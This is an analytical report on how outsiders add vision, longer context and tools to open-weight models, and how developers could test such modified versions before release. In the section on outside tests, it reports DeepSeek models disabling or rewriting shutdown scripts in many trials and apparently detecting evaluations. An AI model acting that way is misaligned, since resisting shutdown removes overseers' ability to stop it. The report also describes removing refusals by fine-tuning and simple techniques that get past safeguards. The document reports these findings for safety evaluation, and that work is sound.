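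None of these methods stops someone who wants to remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for testing. Pretraining filters are harder to undo, but they don't affect a model's willingness to help. For outsiders who mean no harm, the most useful thing a developer could release with the weights may be a few thousand safety examples, covering images and tool calls, to mix into a retrofit's training data.

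## When developers release the missing ability themselves

Someone who needs an ability that a released model lacks can build a retrofit, use somebody else's or wait for the developer to add it. Waiting has often worked: Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all followed text models with official versions that take images or longer inputs, usually two to seven months later. A developer can do a more thorough job than an outsider, but it often changes all the weights, so fewer of the earlier test results still apply. Developers have also seldom published new risk tests with these versions.

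### What a developer has that outsiders lack

A developer still has the original training data and can mix it with the new images, which protects the model's text ability. It also has the resources for far more visual training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek trained its own vision encoder from scratch. One stage of that work used 236 billion tokens of captions, charts and images of text, over 800 times as many as in one pass through the data Baseten used to train its projector.

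Later stages of training are even harder for outsiders to repeat. DeepSeek built practice tasks from the work and failed attempts of its employees and partners. It then trained the final model to imitate more than 40 specialised "teacher" models. Without those teachers, an outsider who damages a skill while adding vision can't repeat this last step to restore it.

A developer can also adapt the architecture in ways that a projector can't. For example, the router in V4.1-Flash applies separate corrections to image and text tokens so that each kind spreads evenly over the experts.

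An outside retrofit still has some advantages. It can be ready within weeks, and if the backbone stays frozen, earlier results on text prompts still hold. The official version may also be too big for the user's hardware. The V4.1-Flash download is about 511 gigabytes, compared with 168 for the vision version of V4 Flash.

### DeepSeek V4 from April to September 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in Pro and Flash versions, as Muller reported in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (2026). The weights handled only text. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the Flash weights with V4-Flash-0731, also text-only.

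In August, a480 and umans-ai published connectors that joined Moonshot's image encoders to V4 Flash. DeepSeek released its own version, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, on 21 August. *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it was available only through the company's paid platform. On the same day, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum, 0rand (2026), wrote that a home-made "vision sidecar" for V4 Flash was almost working. People who wanted to run V4 Flash with images on their own machines had to rely on such retrofits until DeepSeek published the vision model's weights on 31 August.

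DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a new and larger model with 552 billion parameters in its backbone, on 9 September. Its pretraining included images from the start. DeepSeek updated the model's weights on 17 October, bringing the Flash line to five sets of official weights in under six months.

DeepSeek was working on image input months before the outside connectors appeared, so the order of events doesn't show that the connectors prompted it to add vision. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek begins limited testing of vision mode* (2026), some users of DeepSeek's chatbot could try image input on 29 April, five days after V4's release. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* (2026) reported on 9 May that almost all test accounts had the feature. The chatbot may have used a different model from the one released in August.

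The timing of V4.1-Flash supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek could hardly have built the encoder, pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens and completed the later training in the five or six weeks after the start of August. Outside interest might have affected when DeepSeek released Vision-Exp, but there is no evidence either way.

### What the official scores measure

Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, a repost of DeepSeek's model card, compares the vision version with V4-Flash-0731. The first two tests in the table include images.

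| Test | V4-Flash-0731 | Vision-Exp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApexBench | 26.2 | 36.5 | +10.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.2 | 27.3 | +2.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| NL2Repo | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 75.3 | −1.4 |
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 59.3 | +4.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 70.3 | 75.9 | +5.6 |
| DSBench-Hard | 59.6 | 63.6 | +4.0 |
| AutomationBench | 25.1 | 25.7 | +0.6 |

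The text model did not use the images in ApexBench and Agents' Last Exam, so it worked with part of each task missing. The comparison shows what users gain by switching to the new version, but it doesn't isolate the effect of vision. The new version also improved on six of the seven text tests, with an average gain of 2.6 points across all seven, so some of the 10.3-point gain on ApexBench may come from better general agent skills. The gain on Agents' Last Exam is no larger than the average gain on text, so the images may have contributed little there.

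The choice of baseline matters even more. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the July text update raised V4 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 61.8% to 82.7%. Comparing the April preview with Vision-Exp would show a gain of 22 points, but 21 of those came from an update unrelated to images.

DeepSeek ran V4 Flash and Vision-Exp on the text tests with the same harness and settings. If the language model's weights had been frozen, the scores would have differed only by chance, so Vision-Exp's consistent improvement suggests that the continued training changed those weights. If so, an evaluator can't assume that V4 Flash's earlier refusal rates hold for Vision-Exp, even on text-only requests.

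On the visual tests, Vision-Exp came close to Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.8. It scored 64.3 against 65.0 on Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, and 35.0 against 34.0 on ZeroBench. ZeroBench has only 100 tasks, so the one-point lead is a single task.

No published test compares Vision-Exp directly with the outside connectors. umans-ai reports an MMMU score for its connector, but DeepSeek's card has none for Vision-Exp. OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, would fill the gap with little compute. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp* reports that Vision-Exp scored 83.5% on the benchmark's 1,000 questions, in a run that took just over five minutes on four processors. The model did well on questions about documents (90.0%) but poorly on handwriting (58.0%) and handwritten mathematics (49.0%).

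These results also show that too few tokens per image can't be the only reason retrofits misread small text. Vision-Exp uses at most 384 tokens of image content per picture, fewer than the 512 that a480 allowed in training, and still reads documents well. It may fit more of the picture into each token, as V4.1-Flash does by merging 3 × 3 blocks of patches, but better visual training probably explains much of the difference.

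V4.1-Flash did better again, scoring 78.9 on Chartography and 49.0 on ZeroBench, about 14 points above Vision-Exp on each. But DeepSeek gave it tools for these tests, and the Vision-Exp card doesn't mention any, so the gains can't be credited to native training alone. The report's MMMU-Pro score of 56.5% is for the base model, before DeepSeek taught it to reason and follow instructions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 55% of Baseten's retrofit.

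### Llama, Qwen and Kimi

DeepSeek was following an established pattern. The table gives the delay between each model and the official version that added the missing ability.

| Original release | Official addition | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Llama 3.1, July 2024: window raised from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens | 3 months |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision, September 2024: images | 2 months |
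| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | Qwen2.5-1M, January 2025: million-token window | 4 months |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | Qwen2.5-VL, January 2025: images | 4 months |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026: images | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, August 2026: images | 4 months |

Outsiders were much faster with Llama 3. Within weeks, the company Gradient published versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with windows of 262,144 and then over a million tokens. It raised the RoPE base and trained on about 1.4 billion tokens in all. Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens, in six stages, to lengthen the window of its largest Llama 3.1 model. Gradient's million-token window was nominally eight times as long as Meta's.

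Developers can retrain the whole model, but they don't always do so. For Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta trained an image encoder and cross-attention layers but left the language model's weights unchanged, so that the new model could replace Llama 3.1 without changing how it handled text. Baseten and a480 also left the language model unchanged, but Meta had a much larger budget for the added parts. Moonshot instead trained the whole model further for Kimi K2.5.

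Official versions can also lack a combination of abilities that users need. Alibaba released a version of Qwen2.5 with a million-token window and another with image input in the same month, but neither had both. Anyone who needed both still had to modify one of them. Alibaba's next generation partly solved this in September 2025 with Qwen3-VL, which takes images and has a window of about 262,000 tokens.

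### The developers' own safety tests

Meta's work on Llama 3.1 is the clearest example of a developer revisiting safety when it adds an ability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tests of whether the model helped volunteers plan chemical or biological attacks, or carry out cyberattacks. A longer context window also lets an attacker fill the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to respond safely despite such examples, and reports that this worked against prompts with 256 of them.

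For Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta repeated only part of this work. According to the model card, Meta ran additional tests related to chemical and biological weapons and judged that image input was unlikely to have increased the model's scientific capabilities. It reused the cyberattack results from Llama 3.1, reasoning that vision generally has little to do with cyberattacks. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that agents can operate ordinary software through screenshots, because image input can affect which systems a model can use.

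The later releases came with less published safety testing. *Kimi K2.5* and Alibaba's reports on its Qwen extensions concentrate on benchmark scores, and neither Moonshot nor Alibaba seems to have published tests of whether the additions made misuse easier. DeepSeek's model card for Vision-Exp mentions no safety tests. The model's score fell slightly on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, which is mildly reassuring about hacking but doesn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests made through images.

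The V4.1-Flash report has no section on safety either, although its results would have justified one. V4.1-Flash scored 15.3% on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 1.8% for V4 Flash. The score on SEC-Bench Pro, another security test, rose from 30.9% to 62.8%. DeepSeek presents these as capability results, claims a new record among open models, and encourages people to use the skills responsibly. It also reports that agents exploited real vulnerabilities in their test environments during training. These facts are useful for assessing risk, but DeepSeek doesn't compare them with any threshold for release.

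Z.AI took more care over GLM-5.3, which added no new type of input. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company made the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and held back the weights while testing its safety because it had become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. So a developer can treat an update to an existing model as a reason for new tests. But the delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. These researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but anyone can download the weights and check their results.

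### Tests by outside bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models, but mostly the text versions. (NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a text model that Moonshot released between K2 and K2.5. In May 2026 it published one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. Neither evaluation included image input, and the second didn't cover the Flash model, to which a480, umans-ai and DeepSeek itself later added vision.

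NIST's list of CAISI news includes no evaluation of Kimi K2.5, Vision-Exp or V4.1-Flash. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the list also omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which certainly happened.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran after the model's release. Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public API and received no funding or special access from the company. The October version of the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, but when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2%. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. These tests concern how an agent behaves, and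 AsiaOne mentions none that involved images.

DeepSeek has also paid for an outside assessment, but of a text model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. Its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its responses, and extra guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The results without guardrails are more relevant to open weights because people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

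The assessment came out on 26 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name. By then DeepSeek had released Vision-Exp, V4.1-Flash and the October update, none of which the assessment covers.

Outside testers can start sooner when a developer offers a model through an API before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 by API on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their results on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested only hacking, although K3 also takes images, and found that it was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. DeepSeek published Vision-Exp's weights ten days after releasing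 the model by API, but there is no sign that any outside body tested it in that time.

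## How to test modified versions before release

A developer can't test every possible modified version of a model. But most modifications that add vision, long context or tool use follow a few published methods, and their builders have reported enough about data and training to estimate what another would cost. An evaluator can use these methods and cost estimates to choose a few modified versions to test while the developer can still withhold the weights.

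### Choosing which versions to test

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the likely retrofits. These are mainly abilities that the model lacks and rival open models have, plus anything users are asking for.
2. Estimate what each would cost an outsider and how soon after release it could appear.
3. For each serious harm, ask whether a retrofit would remove something that now holds the model back. Image input could matter a lot for help with laboratory work and hardly at all for finding flaws in source code.
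4. Build the strongest version that outsiders could plausibly make, or imitate it with a stand-in, a cheaper setup that gives the model roughly the same ability.
5. Run the modified version, the released version and the best existing open models on the same tests, and give the rivals the same modification where possible.
6. Record which retrofits the tests left out, why, and what would justify testing them later.

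The cost estimate should assume the budget of the best-funded group likely to publish its work, not that of a typical user. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest open models, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. They also note that a single maliciously fine-tuned version can reach many users once somebody shares it. Harmless retrofits can spread the same way. For example, anyone can now download the projector that Baseten paid to train for GLM-5.2.

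There is no agreed standard for building the modified version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends giving auditors full access to a model, because they can't assess the risks of modifying it just by sending prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tests of malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

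### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the most detailed published test of this kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b before its release to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

The tests of gpt-oss assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This adversary could not have trained a similar model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss.

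The team first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained a biology version to use a web browser while answering specialist questions, including a set on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It trained a separate hacking version on 264 security puzzles in a coding environment with a terminal and a browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.

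For comparison, the team ran the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas.

Training improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. The one-point lead is doubtful because OpenAI's model card, which used the release version, puts o3 ahead on the same test, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The fine-tuned model generally scored highest among the open models, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about 3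 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, but it did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

Training barely improved the hacking scores. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise the scores. The trained model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early.

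Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated from repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

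The ceiling measured in the study could be too low because the training sets were small, the harnesses were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Its authors acknowledge most of these limits.

### The rival models did not get the same training

Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. The effect on their conclusion is easier to see with symbols. Let C* be the score of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, R the best score of an unmodified rival, and R* the best score that the rival could reach with the same training. What a release adds to the abilities already available is

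C* − R*

but the study measured

C* − R

If training makes the rival worse, an adversary can keep the unmodified version, so R* is at least as high as R. Apart from noise, the measured gap may therefore overstate what gpt-oss added, but not understate it. This makes the finding of a small added risk more convincing, at least for the modifications the team tried.

The missing training matters more for absolute risk, because R* might already be dangerously high. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level even if each release adds only a little. A developer that compares its model only with existing open models would approve every release in such a series.

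### No tested version of gpt-oss took images

All the modified versions of gpt-oss were text-only. SecureBio's virology test normally includes laboratory images, but Wallace and colleagues gave every model only the 101 questions that don't require them. The full set has 322 questions, according to the model card, so about two-thirds of the questions depend on images. Those would have been a ready-made test for a version with added vision.

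The study used training to try to improve the model's weak results on complex laboratory procedures, but it did not address the other limit that OpenAI cites in biology, the lack of vision. The assumed adversary could have afforded to add vision. The image training that InternVL3.5's developers gave gpt-oss-20b would cost about $30,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per H100-hour, and even several times that amount would fit a million-dollar budget.

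### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR saw an early draft with results from a rehearsal on the closed model o4-mini, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, aimed to either bring out more capability or add evaluations, and would take at most 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

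| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted | Marked urgent | Urgent and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more capability | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

These are METR's figures. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations. The counts probably differ because of the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considers only partly addressed. That recommendation was for clear criteria for placing a model in the High category. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how far below High the fine-tuned model was, or how much capability a retrofit would have to add for it to reach High.

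METR also notes that the review excluded actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to build on. This omission is serious because well-funded companies already publish retrofits this way. Someone who misuses such a model may need very little money or skill, since the start-up has already paid for the difficult retraining.

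METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to the confidential draft, and states that its conclusions did not change.

### Comparable tests in 2026

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since described such a test for Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their results were comparable to those of existing open models.

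Thinking Machines tested a broader range of content than OpenAI did. Its evaluation of harmful content covered text, images and audio, all of which Inkling accepts, in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. But the company describes training its variants only to comply with requests, so its test was apparently narrower than OpenAI's in this respect, since OpenAI also trained for skill in biology and hacking. Such training can show what someone could teach a model, beyond what it can already do once its refusals are removed.

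Z.AI's safety testing of GLM-5.3 was less demanding. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it lasted two weeks, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it involved vetted security partners. Neither mentions a version with the refusals trained away.

Government testing has the same gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published after the model's release, covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers but did not test any version with the trained safeguards removed.

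### A test plan for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a useful example because we know which retrofits people attempted after its release. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.AI opened the model to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June. The model accepted only text, had a context window of a million tokens and could already call tools.

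Image input was an obvious feature to add. In *vision model*, the fifth discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page, DUOWEN asked whether Z.AI would release an open version with vision. The thread lists three rivals that already had it. Z.AI had a vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo, but it was closed.

The first retrofit was finished within about five weeks of the weights' release. Baseten's account of its work has no date, but *fable-glm-vision* credits the method to a write-up by Harry Partridge and quotes passages that also appear on Baseten's page. *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)*, which also credits Partridge, is dated 19 July, 33 days after the release. The write-up must be at least slightly older, since the checkpoint's training alone took about 28 hours at the stated speed.

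The table gives the plan an evaluator could have written in June. The training costs use the same rough formula as the earlier estimate for InternVL3.5, with about 40 billion active parameters and $3 per H100-hour. They leave out staff, data, failed runs and the difficulty of training such a large model, so real costs could be several times higher. Delays without a dated example are guesses.

| Retrofit | Rough cost to an outsider | Delay after release | Cheap stand-in |
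|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | A few hundred dollars for a projector on a cut-down model; about $250,000 to train all the weights | About 5 weeks for the projector; 2 to 6 months for all the weights | Image descriptions supplied as text, or GLM-5V-Turbo |
| Longer context | Nothing to change the setting; at least $1,200 for brief training | Days to weeks | Long files and many worked examples, at several lengths within the existing window |
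| New tools | Mostly staff time and tokens | Same day | Two or three strong harnesses with tools suited to the harm |
| Computer use | At least $13,000 on top of image input | 3 to 6 months | A separate model that finds click positions, or a text list of what is on the screen |

The first figure comes from the July checkpoint, which took 1,750 steps on four H100s, or about 111 processor-hours. The $250,000 figure assumes 380 billion tokens, as in InternVL3.5's training before reinforcement learning. The longer-context figure assumes 1.7 billion tokens, as in the first stage of YaRN training, and the computer-use figure assumes 20 billion, as in OpenCUA-A3B.

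Which added capability to test first depends on the harm. For laboratory assistance, image input should come first, since adding it removes a limit that OpenAI relied on for gpt-oss. For hacking, new tools should come first, because most of the work happens in code and on the command line. Computer use matters more for fraud, where an agent has to get through ordinary websites. A longer context window is a low priority for all three harms, because GLM-5.2 already accepted a million tokens.

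Whether to remove a model's refusals before testing also depends on the type of harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits, so refusals would hardly lower its scores on such tasks. It did refuse some sensitive questions about biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals in either area on a different set of tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An evaluator can measure how often a model refuses in each area in an afternoon, then decide where anti-refusal training is worthwhile.

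The plan also needs an entry for further training in a dangerous skill, even if that training adds no new type of input or tool. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and announced it on 14 August, 59 days after GLM-5.2's weights came out. SemiAnalysis lists Z.AI's scores for both models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
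| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (using flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's data and infrastructure, so these gains suggest roughly the most that outsiders might achieve in two months. Z.AI's results also show that OpenAI's small gains in hacking don't generalise to every model. Wallace and colleagues think their training added little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, whereas GLM-5.2 evidently still had a lot of room to improve.

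### What a description can and can't replace

An evaluator can imitate image input by having a person or another model describe each picture, then giving the description to the text model. If the describer is a freely available model, anyone could assemble the same system on the day of release, so a high score measures what people could do with it rather than just estimating it.

The result will be too high if the describer knows the question, because they will tend to do the difficult part by mentioning the one dial or label that matters. A projector passes on the whole picture and may blur that detail. A general description may omit the detail, which would make the result too low. Evaluators can limit both problems by collecting descriptions before anyone sees the questions, then letting the text model ask the describer follow-up questions in a second run. A third run, without descriptions,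 would be the text-only control.

Written descriptions of images are no use for testing whether a model refuses requests that include images. Even a harmless photograph made LLaVA-1.5-7B far more likely to give unsafe answers, and a written description would not affect the model's internal vectors in the same way.

### Using a better harness in place of training

A stronger harness is the easiest way to approximate the effect of new tools, and testers often use one instead of fine-tuning. It works well for tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Z.AI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 40.5% without tools and 54.7% with them. A stronger harness also helps testers catch weak setups. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommends.

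Testing a model with a harness instead of training it further can give badly misleading results. The best harness raised GLM-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by only 1.7 points, to 82.7%. An evaluator who took this as the limit would have missed the further improvement in GLM-5.3, which was even larger on harder tests. A harness can also overstate the risk if it depends on tools or data that outsiders can't get. The evaluator should therefore list every component and note which ones are public.

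### Borrowing a similar model

The third kind of stand-in is a model that already has the missing ability. For GLM-5.2, Z.AI could have used GLM-5V-Turbo, and outsiders could have used the open model Kimi K2.6. The raw score is hard to interpret because the two models also differ in everything else. It is better to measure what the ability adds to the similar model and apply that gain to the new one:

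estimated score = new model without images + (similar model with images − similar model without images)

Suppose the similar model scores 40% on a set of questions without the images and 55% with them. If the new model scores 45% without them, adding the same 15-point gain gives an estimate of 60% with vision. This assumes both models would gain equally from seeing the images, which is least plausible when one has had much better vision training.

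According to the figures in *Kimi K2.5* and *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, Kimi K2.5 scores more than 30 points higher on MMMU than the GLM-5.2-VL retrofit. Using a natively trained model like Kimi K2.5 as a stand-in would therefore greatly overstate what the first projectors could do. It would overstate by less what an outsider with $250,000 might achieve. A stand-in can also understate the risk if the new model knows much more than it does about the dangerous subject, because better vision would then increase the new model's abilities more.

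The same problem is worse for computer use. GLM-5.2 can get accurate locations from a separate model that finds click positions, or from a text list of screen elements. The July checkpoint's clicks were on average no more accurate than chance, and GLM-5.2-VL doesn't support precise locations at all. Testing GLM-5.2 with either aid would therefore have predicted a far better agent than either retrofit could support. But the score of this combined system should still have counted in the release decision, because anyone could have built it too.

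Stand-ins are most useful for deciding which retrofits to build. If a generous stand-in, such as a description written by an expert who knows the question, leaves the model far below the danger threshold, the evaluator can reasonably skip the retrofit and record why. If a system made entirely of public parts already crosses the threshold, the evaluator can act on that result without building anything more. A retrofit is worth building when the results fall between these two cases. For GLM-5.2, a projector would have cost Z.AI so little that it could have skipped the stand-in and tested the model with a projector attached.

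## Whether release tests should cover likely modifications

Developers of the most capable open-weight models should test them with a short list of likely modifications before release, and leave a margin below the danger threshold for improvements they can't foresee. A margin is a poor substitute for these tests because nobody can say how large it must be to cover an ability the model lacks entirely. Rules and proposals in Europe and the United States give developers some reason to run such tests, but as of December 2026 none clearly requires a developer to test a text model with image input added.

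### The case for testing them

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) suggest in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that developers of closed models could monitor API requests and block risky enhancements, which would reduce the need for exhaustive testing before release. Open-weight developers can't monitor or recall private copies, so by the same reasoning they need to do more before release. Tse and colleagues and OpenAI both accept at least part of this argument. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider a range of modified versions, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to find its worst case.

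Many retrofits are also cheap and easy to predict. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and fine-tuning on cleaner data, and found that the added training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would have. The estimates are old, and they are rough because they come from other researchers' papers, which tend to report flattering comparisons. But later retrofits fit the pattern. After Baseten added vision to GLM-5.2, *fable-glm-vision* reused the recipe from a public write-up, and *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* used much the same approach with an image encoder from Google's Gemma 4.

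The developers who added vision to these models mostly tested whether the models could interpret images. Baseten reports a benchmark score and some tests with photographs of famous people, and the makers of GLM-5.2-VL report MMMU scores by subject. Neither reports a test of whether image input made the model more useful for building weapons or hacking. In its model card, Baseten also asks users not to report problems with its version to Z.AI or Moonshot, so the original developers may not hear of them.

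The spread of such a retrofit is easy to exaggerate. Baseten's main version is a 757-gigabyte download that needs eight data-centre processors, and its Hugging Face page showed 24 downloads in a month. But one person who downloads it could offer it to thousands of people through an API, and a serious attack might need only one capable user.

### Objections and replies

Developers can't test every combination of modifications. The four retrofits in the GLM-5.2 test plan produce 16 versions even if each is only present or absent, and different choices of data and harness add more. Davidson and colleagues found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together, so the combined effect is hard to predict. The Singapore Consensus's doubts about worst-case estimates also support this objection.

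The best reply is that a developer can learn a lot by testing five versions, one with each of the four retrofits and one with all of them. The reply is incomplete because added parts can interfere with each other, as when a command line made Qwen's computer-use agents less successful. It also applies only to capability. Refusals vary too much between fine-tuned versions for a few tests to show how other people's versions will behave, which is another reason to train refusals away before testing.

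Another objection is that testing could burden small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to spare startups and smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a European Commission spokesperson similarly said that businesses making only small changes to models should not be "unduly burdened" with a provider's obligations.

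This objection holds for hobbyists. A rule that made the builder of a $20 weekend project pay for biology tests would end the project and reveal very little about catastrophic risk. The objection is much weaker for a developer like Z.AI. Giving GLM-5.2 vision by training all its weights would take roughly 1% of the compute that went into the model, on the assumptions used below, and training only a projector would take far less. The specialist tests could cost more than the retrofit, but a developer near the danger threshold should pay for the tests anyway. A duty to test could therefore apply only to developers whose models are close to the best open ones.

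Outsiders may also use methods that don't exist at release. Davidson and colleagues expect new enhancements to keep appearing, and conclude that any measurement of dangerous capability is a lower bound. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a developer can't test a method that nobody has invented. But it doesn't justify ignoring known methods. The 2026 addition of vision to GLM-5.2 used a variant of the LLaVA recipe from 2023, and YaRN also dates from 2023. If a new method does appear, the developer can test the old model with it and publish a warning, even though it can't take the model back.

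Finally, a retrofit may add little risk if other open models already have the same ability. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with existing open ones and gave weight to the small differences they found. This can be a good reason to release a model, but only if someone has measured the difference. Kimi K2.6 already accepts images, for example, but a retrofitted GLM-5.2 could still be more dangerous if the harm depends on combining vision with a skill in which GLM-5.2 is stronger. If the unmodified rival scores higher than the retrofitted model on the relevant test, the developer can stop testing. Even then, the warning from OpenAI's researchers about a series of small additions applies.

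### Three release policies

A developer can test only the version it releases, test a short list of likely versions, or require the score to stay some distance below the danger threshold. DeepSeek and Z.AI have mostly followed the first policy in what they publish. The second and third fit into one rule: release the weights only if

S + m < T

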